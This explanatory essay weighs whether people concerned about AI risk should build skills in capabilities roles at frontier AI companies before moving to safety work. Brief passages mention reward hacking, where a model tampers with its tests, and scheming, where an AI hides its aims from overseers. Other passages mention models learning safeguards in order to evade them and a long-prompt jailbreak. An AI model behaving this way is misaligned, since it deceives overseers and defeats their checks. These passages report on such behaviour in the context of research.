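# Building frontier AI skills first, then moving to AI safety work

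## What the advice is and how 80,000 Hours has treated it

Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI start their careers by making AI more capable. They take a research or engineering job at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and plan to use the skills they learn there in safety work a few years later. Researchers have argued about this plan since at least 2018, and much of the argument has involved 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to tackle large global problems.

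An engineer might apply to several safety teams, get no offers, and then be offered a job on a frontier company's pretraining team. The engineer would rather work on safety, but expects two years of training large models to make the next round of applications much stronger, and so accepts the job and plans to move to safety afterwards.

The job in this example is capabilities work, which is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable. Safety work is research or engineering aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. Some projects are both. In Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the engineer Daniel Ziegler describes how OpenAI's safety team got a simulated hopping leg to do a backflip. People picked the better of two attempts a few hundred times, and the system learned from their choices what they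 wanted. The team was looking for a way to give AI systems the right objective, but the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also makes models more useful. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) acknowledges that it has arguably sped up the whole field.

The engineer's offer is less ambiguous. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. A pretraining team chooses the data, the model's design and the settings for the run. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards whatever earns reward, so RL teams spend much of their time building tasks and ways to score them. Infrastructure teams write the software that lets thousands of chips train or run one model, and that keeps the run going when some chips fail.

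The engineer hopes to leave with career capital, 80,000 Hours' term for the skills, connections and credentials that a job gives a person for later work. The organisation also counts character as career capital, which matters here because two years among colleagues with other priorities could change what the engineer wants to do next.

A person can join the same company under two other plans. One is to join its safety team immediately, which 80,000 Hours recommends to people suited to the work. The other is to help the company win, in the belief that a responsible company at the frontier could set safety standards for its rivals or give credible warning of dangers in its own systems. Someone who believes this sees capabilities work as a contribution in itself, while the engineer who plans to move to safety later sees it as a drawback that the safety work has to make up for.

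### The advice of 2018

An early version of the advice appeared in 2018, when Rob Bensinger published an email from the AI researcher Andrew Critch as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Critch was uneasy about telling people who care about safety to go into capabilities research, but he made an exception for very junior researchers who use general AI research to build their skills until they can contribute to safety.

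He feared that these recruits would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies would then fill up with concerned people, and everyone would feel safer while the research that mattered went undone. He was not troubled by the prospect of the recruits speeding up AI.

This point was about what advisers should tell people in general. Critch was more encouraging to individuals who were worried about AI and considering capabilities research. He suggested that they first get into a good graduate school and work on whatever improved their own understanding of safety, without claiming that the results helped anyone else. Once they could contribute to safety research, they should move to it directly.

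The engineer also plans to learn before contributing, but in a different setting. A graduate student can pick projects based on what they will learn, while a company chooses its pretraining team's projects to produce a stronger model. So Critch's email supports learning first, but leaves open whether a frontier company is a good place to do it.

In the podcast interview later the same year, Robert Wiblin asked Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, an engineer who had moved from OpenAI to Google Brain, whether there was much value in doing capabilities work at an important organisation while believing that safety deserved more weight. Ziegler thought it helped to have more such people around, but that working on safety directly was significantly more valuable. Olsson answered that belonging to an organisation and "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan". But she did not object to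 taking a less relevant project for the experience if it offered better mentorship, and she cited Critch's view that newcomers need not contribute straight away.

Ziegler's route is evidence that the detour was not always necessary. He told Wiblin and Harris that he left a PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks reading from a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning and reproducing a handful of them, and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. He admitted that his knowledge was still shaky after the six weeks, and both guests attributed much to luck and timing. The engineer in the example has already tried the direct route, and it hasn't worked so far.

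### The 2023 survey

In 2023, 80,000 Hours consulted a wider group for *Anonymous advice*, asking the 22 people it thought best informed whether someone who wants to help prevent an AI-related catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. It knew that they held a range of views. Eleven replied, and it published their answers in full, lightly edited and without names.

The answers fall roughly as follows:

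| Verdict on capabilities roles | Respondents | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly in favour | 3 | One person adds little to progress and can gain a lot in skills or influence |
| In favour, with conditions | 3 | The work overlaps with safety research, or the person guards against a change of views, or the job builds trust between companies |
| Depends on the work, with caution or scepticism as the default | 2 | Kinds of capabilities work differ greatly in their effects |
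| Against | 3 | AI is already advancing faster than the ability to make it safe |

The question was broader than the engineer's, and some of the answers change when applied to a pretraining job. One of the two respondents in the "depends" row advises against work that makes training large models more efficient, which is a good part of what a pretraining team does. The respondent holds this view even where the work brings "a learning or career upside", unless it also has a clear safety benefit or comes with careful mitigation. The answer closest to a direct endorsement favours capabilities roles "for skilling up" if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and continues to read about it, and opposes them otherwise.

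The answers of eleven hand-picked people cannot show how common each view is. 80,000 Hours sought a range of opinion, so its method would produce a fairly even split, roughly as it found, and half of those it asked did not answer. Anonymity probably made the answers franker, but it also prevents readers from checking which respondents are paid by the companies in question. 80,000 Hours describes the answers only as a reasonable representation of the range of views. They do show that well-informed people disagreed in 2023 about whether the plan was helpful or seriously harmful.

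### The career review and its rewrite

80,000 Hours drew on the survey for its June 2023 career review of working at leading AI labs, which was fairly favourable to the plan. The review said that career capital was probably the biggest effect of such a job for people early in their careers, since they were unlikely to have much impact for good or bad. It thought that many capabilities roles, "especially more junior ones", would do no harm and could do some good. It also said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety".

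Even so, its best guess was that advancing AI capabilities broadly was "probably harmful". It also advised readers to refuse some jobs, including work on making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they felt very good about the lab. A pretraining offer would have been doubtful under the 2023 advice too, though a junior job elsewhere in the company might well have been acceptable.

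In May 2024 the organisation decided to rewrite the review because the events of the past year had made it more concerned about these companies. It also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should join them. Most of the events the review describes happened at OpenAI. In autumn 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Altman regained control after employees threatened to leave, and board members lost their seats. In spring 2024 several senior members of the company's "superalignment" safety team resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it. Until that May, the company had also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

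The rewritten review, published in August 2024, kept its overall verdict of "it's complicated" but changed the default advice. 80,000 Hours now thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier companies probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI, and it recommends "steering clear" of them. These include research and engineering on more powerful models, as well as product, sales, communications, HR and operations. 80,000 Hours still recommends roles in technical safety, information security and some kinds of governance work. It also still thinks that, for many people, the career capital from a frontier company is among the best they can get for safety work.

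The warning has one exception, for readers who trust a company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". This covers people who want to help the company win. Only a footnote covers an engineer who has doubts about the company but wants its training anyway. It discusses whether it can be right to accept a somewhat harmful role for a while if that allows more good over a whole career.

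In the footnote, 80,000 Hours first sets out the case in favour, quoting one of the survey's respondents at length. The argument is that so many people already work on capabilities that one more adds little, while the learning and connections could make that person far more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours then says that it is "wary of this kind of argument", because people can use it to justify unethical actions. Its general advice is to try hard to find another way, for instance by building the same career capital somewhere else. But it considers a flat ban on anything that might cause harm as part of a plan to do more good "too extreme and dogmatic", and admits that it has no fully general guidance. It advises anyone facing the choice to think very carefully and talk to other people.

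This is reluctant permission, and the engineer has to justify taking the job. Before accepting, the review also advises looking for comparable training in preferable places: government institutes, nonprofit research organisations such as METR, academic groups, and companies that build AI products without pushing the frontier.

The organisation is not a wholly independent judge. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

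Parts of the review are also out of date. It lists the leading companies "as of summer 2024", including Meta, describes Yann LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, and ranks companies by safety scores from the same period. Later edits extended its account of OpenAI's legal fight over nonprofit control into 2025 and corrected the names of the American and British government institutes. For the engineer, the most outdated passage is probably the one that rates work done after pretraining as less likely to hasten very powerful AI. It predates the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, which owed much of their improvement to RL, so it is a poor guide to choosing between a pretraining job and an RL job. The review also describes powerful general AI as arriving "potentially in the next few decades". In a more recent interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, 80,000 Hours cofounder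 Benjamin Todd sets out scenarios that begin with artificial general intelligence by 2029.

### The job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which lists roles for their direct impact, the career capital they offer, or both. It says that a listing endorses the role and not the employer, and that it "almost never makes sense" to take a directly and very harmful role for the greater good. But it also says that a role at a harmful organisation can be worth taking for the skills, as long as the role itself does not directly cause a lot of harm. 80,000 Hours therefore accepts the reasoning behind the engineer's plan, but the staff who run the board say their policy is to post no capabilities roles at frontier companies, which rules out the pretraining job.

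In February 2024, 80,000 Hours still defended listing non-safety roles at AI labs, arguing that such a job could be the best next step for some readers. By the middle of that year, it had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many 80,000 Hours readers, say the organisation does not keep to the policy. One complained of capabilities and lobbying jobs among dozens of listings at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The job board's staff asked which roles the critic meant and said they would welcome corrections. When another critic supplied titles, the staff took down one, a software engineering post on a team handling human data, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the advert they had first seen. They left up others, including listings for a product research engineer, a prompt engineer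 and an IT support job.

The board's staff normally spend less than a minute on each role of a familiar type, so mistakes are likely. It is harder to blame haste for the jobs that stayed up. None of their titles suggests training a frontier model, so they break no rule on a narrow reading of "capabilities". But the career review also tells readers to avoid product and operations roles, and a reader who followed it would turn down some jobs the board has advertised.

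## The case for learning at the frontier first

The engineer's plan depends on the claims that safety teams need the skills people learn in pretraining, RL and infrastructure jobs, and that a frontier company is the best place to learn them.

### How safety teams use the skills

RL matters to safety teams because some of the failures they worry about arise during RL. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests its code is supposed to pass. Researchers have found that a model that learns to cheat this way can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert lists a reproduction of this effect among the recent work of its Model Transparency team.

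To run such an experiment, a researcher builds tasks with a loophole in the scoring, trains a model on them until it finds the loophole, and then tests the model on unrelated tasks. Much of this is ordinary RL work. The researcher has to know whether a rising score means the model is learning or cheating, and when something in the training run has broken.

Pretraining skills help with questions about what data a model should be trained on. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, gave Wiblin an example in December 2025. Two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) to the pretraining data, to make models more useful for that research. Shah said opinion had since shifted towards filtering it out. A model trained on a lot of text about malicious AI might adopt a malicious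 persona after poor later training or a badly chosen prompt. It might also learn the planned safeguards in detail, which would make them easier to evade.

Shah was describing a change of opinion and cited no experiment. To test his new view, a team would have to pretrain at least two models on data that differed only in the filtered documents, give them the same later training, and compare their behaviour. Someone with pretraining experience would know how to build the filter and how large a difference to expect between two runs by chance.

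Infrastructure skills are in demand in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One method, dictionary learning, trains a second model to break the first one's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Nick Joseph, then in charge of pretraining at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in May 2024 about a feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When the interpretability team strengthened it, the model talked about the bridge more.

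Such results take a lot of engineering. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advert, training dictionary models is a lot like pretraining, with stable jobs running across thousands of chips. The team also collects and shuffles petabytes of data on models' internal activity, and runs models on custom software that lets researchers edit that activity partway through a computation. Anthropic describes engineering and infrastructure as a bottleneck for the research.

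### What safety teams ask for

A safety team can find a skill useful without requiring it of new recruits. Job adverts from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what teams require, though teams may also have preferences they don't list.

OpenAI asks for the most experience. For *Researcher, Alignment Training* (2026), it wants a senior researcher with exceptional depth in large-scale training. The job involves deciding how models should behave and designing training to teach that behavior. For another alignment post, OpenAI looks for hands-on experience training, evaluating or debugging large models, and mentions RL and later-stage training as relevant backgrounds. Two years of pretraining would help the engineer qualify for the second job, but might not be enough for the first. A third team, which works on the safety of AI agents, welcomes people whose earlier work was outside safety, so OpenAI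 does not appear to hold a capabilities background against applicants.

Other employers treat the same experience as helpful but not required. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system hides misaligned aims from the people overseeing it. For its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* role, Apollo lists hands-on RL training of language models as one of six strengths and says successful candidates are likely to excel at one or several of them. It requires no industry experience and welcomes self-taught applicants. The AI Security Institute requires research engineers to have strong software skills and some experience working with language models at scale, which can mean evaluating or deploying them. It treats experience of training models with more than about 100 billion parameters as a "useful signal".

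METR, which measures what AI models can do, did not ask for pretraining or RL experience in two recent job adverts. For *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, it requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail. For *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, it wants some mixture of research and engineering skills, including familiarity with what makes frontier research projects succeed or fail. A job at an AI company would teach that familiarity well. But METR judges applicants mainly through work tests, so a famous employer should count for less there than with a recruiter who starts from the CV. In 2024, METR did ask candidates for one post to have played a significant role in training or optimising a large model.

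Anthropic's interpretability job is a useful test because the work closely resembles pretraining. Anthropic asks for five to ten or more years of building software and treats experience with large distributed systems as a bonus. It requires no research experience, although another version of the advert asked for some. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), an advert for broader safety research, Anthropic accepts a significant background in software, machine learning or research engineering, but it also wants some familiarity with safety research, which a pretraining job would not provide.

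### The demand for engineers

Joseph thought that people who wanted to work on safety undervalued engineering relative to research, and that 80,000 Hours had encouraged this by steering them towards PhDs. Coming up with a new model design might take an hour, he said, while implementing it takes a week and analysing the results takes a few days. Better tools also change what people study, since researchers tend to avoid topics whose experiments are slow and painful to run. He guessed that 60% or 70% of his team were stronger at engineering than at research, and he was most excited to hire engineers.

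Joseph's team trained Claude, so his figure describes hiring for capabilities work. Shah's evidence comes from a safety team and supports the same conclusion. He told Wiblin that over the previous year or two his team had come to need people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who wanted to find the ideal method and publish it. The team has plenty of ideas, and the hard part is building them into Gemini, Google's main model. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred constraints, such as following instructions, responding quickly and speaking many languages, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of them. Shah therefore wants more software engineering relative to machine learning research than he used to. He still values research judgement, partly because the team has to design good tests of its own systems.

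This is good evidence that safety teams need engineers, but much weaker evidence that they need people from pretraining or RL teams. Joseph himself said that someone with a decade of software experience at an ordinary technology company could learn the necessary machine learning very quickly.

Someone who can get an offer from a frontier pretraining team is probably already a good enough engineer for many safety teams. The safety teams that rejected the engineer may have wanted more knowledge of safety research or better evidence of research judgement, or they may have had stronger applicants. Two years of pretraining work would help with some of these problems and do little for others, so the engineer should try to find out which one applied before accepting the job.

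The field may also have a greater shortage of people who are not researchers. Two organisations that run talent programmes for AI safety argued in 2026 that one of the largest gaps was in competent generalists, such as programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff. They reported that research adverts often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other roles often drew five at most. The organisations had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were launching a programme to train generalists. They also did not claim that generalists matter more than researchers. Still, an engineer who would be equally happy running a research programme has little reason to spend two years on pretraining first.

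### What a frontier company offers

Three respondents to the 2023 survey by 80,000 Hours describe what a person can gain at a frontier company. Respondent 1 calls the companies a great place to pick up good skills. This respondent thinks people early in their careers should probably accept an offer if the job interests and suits them more than their other options. The respondent expects the skills they build to do more good than their junior work on capabilities does harm, even if capabilities work is fairly harmful overall. This argument would not work for someone confident that capabilities work is extremely harmful.

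Respondent 1 also recommends asking for work on the company's safety team first, and thinks people in other roles can often shift towards safety projects. This would make what they learn more relevant to their later work. The recommendation does not cover jobs such as fundraising or promoting the company's results, which teach little that transfers to safety.

Respondent 8 sees breadth as a major benefit. Interpretability was once on the margins of safety research and is now a leading approach. The respondent expects the same to happen to other subjects that look like capabilities work today, such as systems that keep learning after their initial training. People who have worked on those subjects could then bring their knowledge into safety. Respondent 8 also wants people who worry about AI to become prominent across the field. In the respondent's view, much of the good that safety researchers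 do comes from influencing colleagues and organisations, because people outside safety teams have to adopt their ideas. The respondent also thinks that one more person adds little to the pace of AI progress.

Respondent 10 lists understanding of AI, connections and accomplishments among the gains, and also thinks employees can serve as part of a company's "conscience". The respondent says employees should spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, and use the rest to understand the company's decisions and object when something troubles them. The respondent thinks criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer.

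The engineer can use what they learned in any later job, but most of their influence depends on staying at the company. Two years is also a short time to gain much influence, and another respondent would take a capabilities role to lobby for safety only if it were very senior. The argument from influence therefore works best for someone who moves to a safety team at the same company. That person would already know the people who maintain the model and would have earned some of their trust, which should help with the difficulty Shah describes. Someone who left for METR or a government institute would keep their contacts but lose most of their say in what the company does.

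### Joseph's argument for capabilities roles

Joseph was sceptical of taking a capabilities job for the career capital, because he thought people in such a young and fast-growing field could contribute sooner. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he instead defended these jobs by arguing that the work can be directly useful at the right company.

Joseph sees safety and capabilities as intertwined. For example, Anthropic's safety researchers discovered that a user could get past a model's safeguards by filling a very long prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour. They could study this only because the company had built models that accept very long prompts. He also hoped that a company at the frontier could set an example for its rivals by releasing models responsibly.

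One episode reassured Joseph that he was "maybe not doing evil". Early in the work on Claude 3 Opus, several problems came up at once and his team lacked the capacity for one critical research project, so he asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, to help. Perez and most of his team worked on it for the next two weeks. Joseph concluded that the safety team also thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

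Wiblin raised a common objection with Joseph, asking why anyone should train a stronger model when researchers had not come close to learning all they could from existing ones. Joseph agreed that plenty of work remained. But he expected safety work to be best targeted in the last year before artificial general intelligence, and he wanted researchers to be ready to use that time.

He advised candidates to check these claims for themselves by asking a company's staff how their capabilities work leads to a better outcome, talking to safety researchers inside and outside the company, and looking at its record and governance. They could also ask whether the world would be on a better path if that particular company had better models.

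Someone who answers yes has a reason to take the pretraining job even if they never move to safety, so their plan is really to help the company win. The argument doesn't help the engineer in the example, who has doubts about the company and wants the training. Joseph and the safety colleagues whose help reassured him also had a stake in the answer, since they all worked for Anthropic.

### Learning the skills elsewhere

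Joseph said engineering skills are in some ways the easiest to learn because so many places teach them. He suggested working at any engineering job with the smartest people and the most complex systems available. People can also learn by contributing to open-source software, where experienced maintainers review their work and future employers can see it. Someone interested in training data could write software to process Common Crawl, a public copy of a large part of the web, and then train models on the result.

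80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* also advises strong software engineers that they could apply for some safety jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. It gives two employers' rough tests of readiness. Google DeepMind's safety team was interested in people who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview someone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

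Both tests date from before AI agents could do much of this work, so passing them now proves less about the applicant. The AI Security Institute now requires candidates to be able to direct AI agents and check the quality of what they produce, a skill that people can practise almost anywhere.

Some employers outside the frontier companies also teach the specialised skills. The AI Security Institute offers staff ample computing power and access to several companies' models before release, and its projects include building large-scale RL pipelines. Apollo studies how RL produces reward-seeking behaviour, and its partnerships give staff access to a wider range of models than any single company could offer. University groups work on interpretability and on inputs designed to fool models. An engineer in one of these jobs would learn while doing safety work, so these jobs are better than the pretraining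 job for most people who could get either.

However, the engineer in the example has already failed to get a safety job. A safety fellowship, which usually offers a few months of research under a mentor, may be easier to get. The institute counts training in programmes such as MATS in favour of its research scientist applicants. But fellowships have become common (one estimate from within the field is that there will be over 2,000 places in 2026), so completing one may no longer make an applicant stand out.

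Holden Karnofsky goes further in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks it is bad to rush into a job that is a mediocre fit, and better, if necessary, to stay out of AI jobs while building skills and waiting for a great fit. His concern is fit, and a pretraining job might suit the engineer very well. He was also writing about powerful AI that might arrive "in the coming decades", and a long wait does more harm if it arrives sooner.

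Some things are still very hard to learn outside a frontier company. Joseph said that when extra computing power fails to improve a model, it is hard to tell whether the team has made a mistake or reached a real limit. People learn to tell the difference by working on very large training runs, which few organisations can afford. They also learn by watching experts. When Joseph joined Anthropic, he had to spread the training of a language model across many chips. Tom Brown, who had done the same for OpenAI's GPT-3, booked an eight-hour meeting in which Joseph watched him write the code. Joseph said that working this closely with people teaches details they would leave out if simply asked for advice, such as how they track down a particular sort of bug.

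A company's safety team can teach much of this too. Anthropic's interpretability engineers run jobs across thousands of chips, and Shah's team learns how to get a change into Gemini. A pretraining job adds direct experience of the main training run, which few of the safety jobs described above require. For the engineer, the pretraining offer makes most sense as preparation for work such as OpenAI's alignment training. Someone who has spent those years at a demanding software company could qualify for either METR's evaluation job or Anthropic's interpretability job.

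## The case against: speeding up AI

During the two years the engineer spends learning to train large models, they also make those models more capable. Critics of the plan think this does more harm than the engineer could later make up for. They expect very powerful AI to be catastrophic if it arrives before researchers know how to control it, so anything that speeds up its arrival takes away time that safety research needs.

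### The objection

Respondent 3 in the 2023 survey by 80,000 Hours makes this argument most fully. The respondent expects that if companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) well before anyone knows how to aim it, the most over-optimistic of them will release it and kill everyone. The respondent therefore thinks that while capabilities are ahead of safety, capabilities work mainly serves to "hasten the destruction of everything". The respondent accepts that an employee learns about current research and may influence colleagues, but considers these benefits tiny by comparison. The respondent also argues that taking the job weakens the message concerned people could send by refusing such work.

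Respondent 3 also explains why a larger safety field could not make up the lost time. Some problems need a long sequence of steps, each depending on the one before. Suppose such a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that disaster comes five years after AGI is invented. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those five years, but they would need 10 years before AGI to solve the other half. If AGI arrives in nine years, they will not finish in time.

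Respondent 9 adds that talent in AI is extremely concentrated, and that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large amount of progress. A talented person who chooses safety over capabilities therefore both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. Respondent 5 is most worried about people who publish advances, release models openly or make the industry look so profitable that others join it. This respondent would accept an AI job at a company that keeps its research secret and does not advance the state of the art. A frontier pretraining team may well keep its methods secret, but its purpose is to advance the state of the art.

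In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, a post from June 2025, Joe Rogero flatly advises software engineers against taking such jobs. He used to accept the argument that the jobs are worth taking to build skills, until a coworker pointed out how high the hiring bar is. He now thinks anyone who can get a machine learning research job at a frontier company is probably good enough to do high-quality research elsewhere. He adds that the companies are poor places to learn because they have chaotic team structures, high turnover and little direct mentorship.

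The point about the hiring bar is strong and matches what safety teams' job adverts suggest about engineering skill. It is less convincing for the engineer in the example, whom several safety teams have already turned down. The claim about mentorship is harder to accept as a general rule, because Nick Joseph worked closely with an expert at Anthropic.

### Mowshowitz's objection, and his view of Anthropic since

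Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raised the objection on 80,000 Hours' own podcast in 2024. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he told Robert Wiblin that the organisation's guidelines on this question were "very wrong". He thought it reasonable to take a safety role at a company after checking that its safety work was genuine. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his view of the danger to build frontier models for career capital or influence.

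His reasoning depends on how few people do this work. He estimated that "hundreds of people, maybe low thousands" directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways, and urged listeners not to join them. He said someone who needs experience with AI can get it at almost any other company that builds AI products, while contributing "orders of magnitude less" to the problem. He also doubted that career capital was worth much in AI, where people with real skills can show them by building things.

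Wiblin replied that advisers whose judgement he usually trusted held views across the whole range, and that some thought it insane not to take almost any role at these companies. Mowshowitz was criticising an older version of the organisation's advice, which was more favourable to such roles. The rewrite later that year came much closer to his view, but its footnote on accepting a somewhat harmful job for a while leaves open the plan he rejects.

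Mowshowitz has since become warmer towards Anthropic. In September 2025, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he told the host, Nathan Labenz, that working there seemed "clearly" a good idea for someone whose alternative was "doing basically nothing", though he thought several other organisations were presumably better choices. In early 2026, in the same podcast's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, he called Anthropic "the most accelerationist company in the world", but also said humanity's chances were substantially better if Anthropic was the company that tried to align very powerful AI.

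These remarks are a partial concession to people who want to help Anthropic win, but they support the engineer's case much less. Mowshowitz did not say whether he meant capabilities roles, and an engineer who could work at an ordinary software company while applying for safety jobs has a better alternative than doing nothing. He had already treated Anthropic as a possible exception in 2024, for people who investigated it themselves and were ready to leave at once if asked to do something harmful.

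### Which work speeds AI up most

People learn the skills the plan recommends largely by doing the work its critics most want them to avoid. Respondent 6 in the survey by 80,000 Hours thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad, but makes an exception for work on the bottlenecks to AGI. The biggest category of this work is making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, for example through better model designs, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), lower-precision arithmetic and better hardware. The respondent advises against doing such work even to learn, and this advice applies to infrastructure teams as well as pretraining teams because both do much of it.

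Respondent 6 concedes that some of this work matters less than it seems, because it suits only today's hardware or other teams are about to do the same thing. They also tell students not to worry, since most student projects make little difference and most academic machine learning does not address the bottlenecks. Someone who can learn to train models at a university can therefore avoid most of the harm.

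80,000 Hours gives a similar ranking in its 2024 career review. It thinks scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power and data, probably does the most to speed up the development of very powerful AI. Better model designs, other algorithmic improvements and better data may also matter a lot. It rates work done after pretraining lower because it expects the next generation of models to improve mainly through scale, data and algorithms.

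That is no longer a good reason to treat an RL job as the safer choice, because companies now scale RL too. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, the host described the job of his guest, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, as "scaling RL". On The Cognitive Revolution a few months later, Mowshowitz used reasoning models as his example of a new paradigm large enough to move AGI forecasts earlier. Neither remark shows whether RL or pretraining now contributes more.

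Labenz summarised Mowshowitz as thinking that RL also makes models less aligned in fundamental ways. If so, an engineer who makes RL more powerful could both bring the danger closer and make it worse. Fine-tuning a model for a hospital's paperwork would do far less to speed up frontier AI than either job.

Some people doubt that speeding up AI is harmful at all. Their best argument is that slowing research could create what 80,000 Hours calls a hardware overhang. If research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough could immediately run on a huge amount of computing power, and AI would improve too fast for society to adapt. Faster progress now might make the later stages slower and safer. Mowshowitz gives this argument some weight but rejects the conclusion.

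The overhang argument supports spending more on computing power early, so that less is left over for a sudden jump. It is a poor defence of the engineer's job, because a pretraining team that finds a more efficient method gets more out of every existing and future chip rather than using up spare ones.

### How much one person adds

Supporters of the plan usually reply that one more person makes almost no difference. Respondent 8 in the survey by 80,000 Hours tries to estimate the effect. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. If a year's work by the whole field brings very powerful AI one year closer, and everyone contributes equally, then one extra person brings it closer by about an hour and a half for each year of work.

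But NeurIPS authors are a poor stand-in for a frontier company's staff, because many of them work on subjects that have little to do with training the largest models. With 1,000 people at the frontier, which fits Mowshowitz's guess, the same calculation gives nearly nine hours a year. If the engineer is also ten times as productive as the average person there, the figure rises to more than three and a half days. Respondent 11, who supports some capabilities roles at large companies, recognises that productivity can vary even more. The respondent would want an employee whose insight could bring AGI forward by six months to consider keeping it from the company, even though the employee's job is to produce such insights.

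A junior engineer is unlikely to be ten times as productive as experienced colleagues, and 80,000 Hours' respondents 1 and 10 think the harm from one ordinary employee is usually small enough to be outweighed. However, the plan works best for people who learn quickly, who are also the ones who will be useful to the pretraining team before they leave.

These calculations also assume that only people drive progress. If computing power is the limit, an extra researcher may mostly compete with colleagues for chips to run experiments. Benjamin Todd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026 that chip factories had almost no spare capacity and that the growth of computing power would probably slow in the late 2020s. He thought it quite possible that better algorithms alone would not suddenly accelerate progress, which would then depend on building far more chips.

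When chips are scarce, getting more out of them becomes more valuable. Pretraining and infrastructure engineers do this work, so the shortage is a weaker defense of taking such a job than it first appears. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, an engineer who fixes a fault that wastes 1% of the running time has in effect added 1,000 chips. 80,000 Hours also points out that frontier companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest they are short of talent.

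An engineer's effect becomes even harder to estimate as AI does more of the research. They could matter less because the work would go ahead without them, or more because they could direct many agents at once. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution in early 2026 that humans had stopped writing the code, but that AI would reach its endgame only when human research talent no longer mattered.

Even a tiny effect can matter when the stakes are this high. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. Losing nine hours would then raise that chance by about 1 in 100,000, or about 80,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Losing an hour and a half, respondent 8's figure, would still mean more than 13,000 expected deaths.

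By the same arithmetic, a small contribution to safety is enormously valuable, so the engineer needs to weigh that benefit against the harm from speeding up AI. A contributor to an online forum did this by headcount, writing that about ten times as many people work on capabilities as on alignment, so someone could spend a year on each and lose only about 10% of their impact.

This works if the whole capabilities field does as much harm in a year as the whole safety field does good. An average capabilities worker then does a tenth as much harm as an average safety worker does good. More generally, let H be the yearly harm done by the capabilities field, B the yearly good done by the safety field, and k the engineer's effect on progress relative to an average capabilities worker. Two years on a pretraining team then cancel 2 × k × (H/B) ÷ 10 years of average safety work:

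| Harm of the capabilities field compared with the good of the safety field (H/B) | Engineer's effect compared with an average capabilities worker (k) | Safety work needed to make up for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | About ten weeks |
| Equal | 10 times | 2 years |
| 10 times | Equal | 2 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 20 years |

People can only guess at H and B, and someone who accepts respondent 3's argument would put the ratio far above ten. The calculation also leaves out any safety work the person could have done during the year spent on capabilities. Someone with a safety offer would lose much more than 10% by giving up that work. The engineer has no such offer and loses less, but would need to do unusually good work later to make up for anything like the bottom row.

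The forum contributor recommends only capabilities jobs that are not maximally harmful, preferably in applications, and warns against companies with bad safety cultures that are explicitly trying to build AGI. The argument therefore supports learning at an ordinary AI company more than it supports accepting the pretraining offer.

### Whether someone else would do the work anyway

Another defence is replaceability, the argument that a job's harm does not count because someone else would have done the job. Frontier companies get many applications, so if the engineer turns down the offer, the pretraining team will hire the next person on its list.

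80,000 Hours does not think this argument is strong. The company's offer suggests that the engineer would do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. A larger supply of talent also lets a company get more work done. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It adds that common-sense morality gives people a reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if it would happen anyway.

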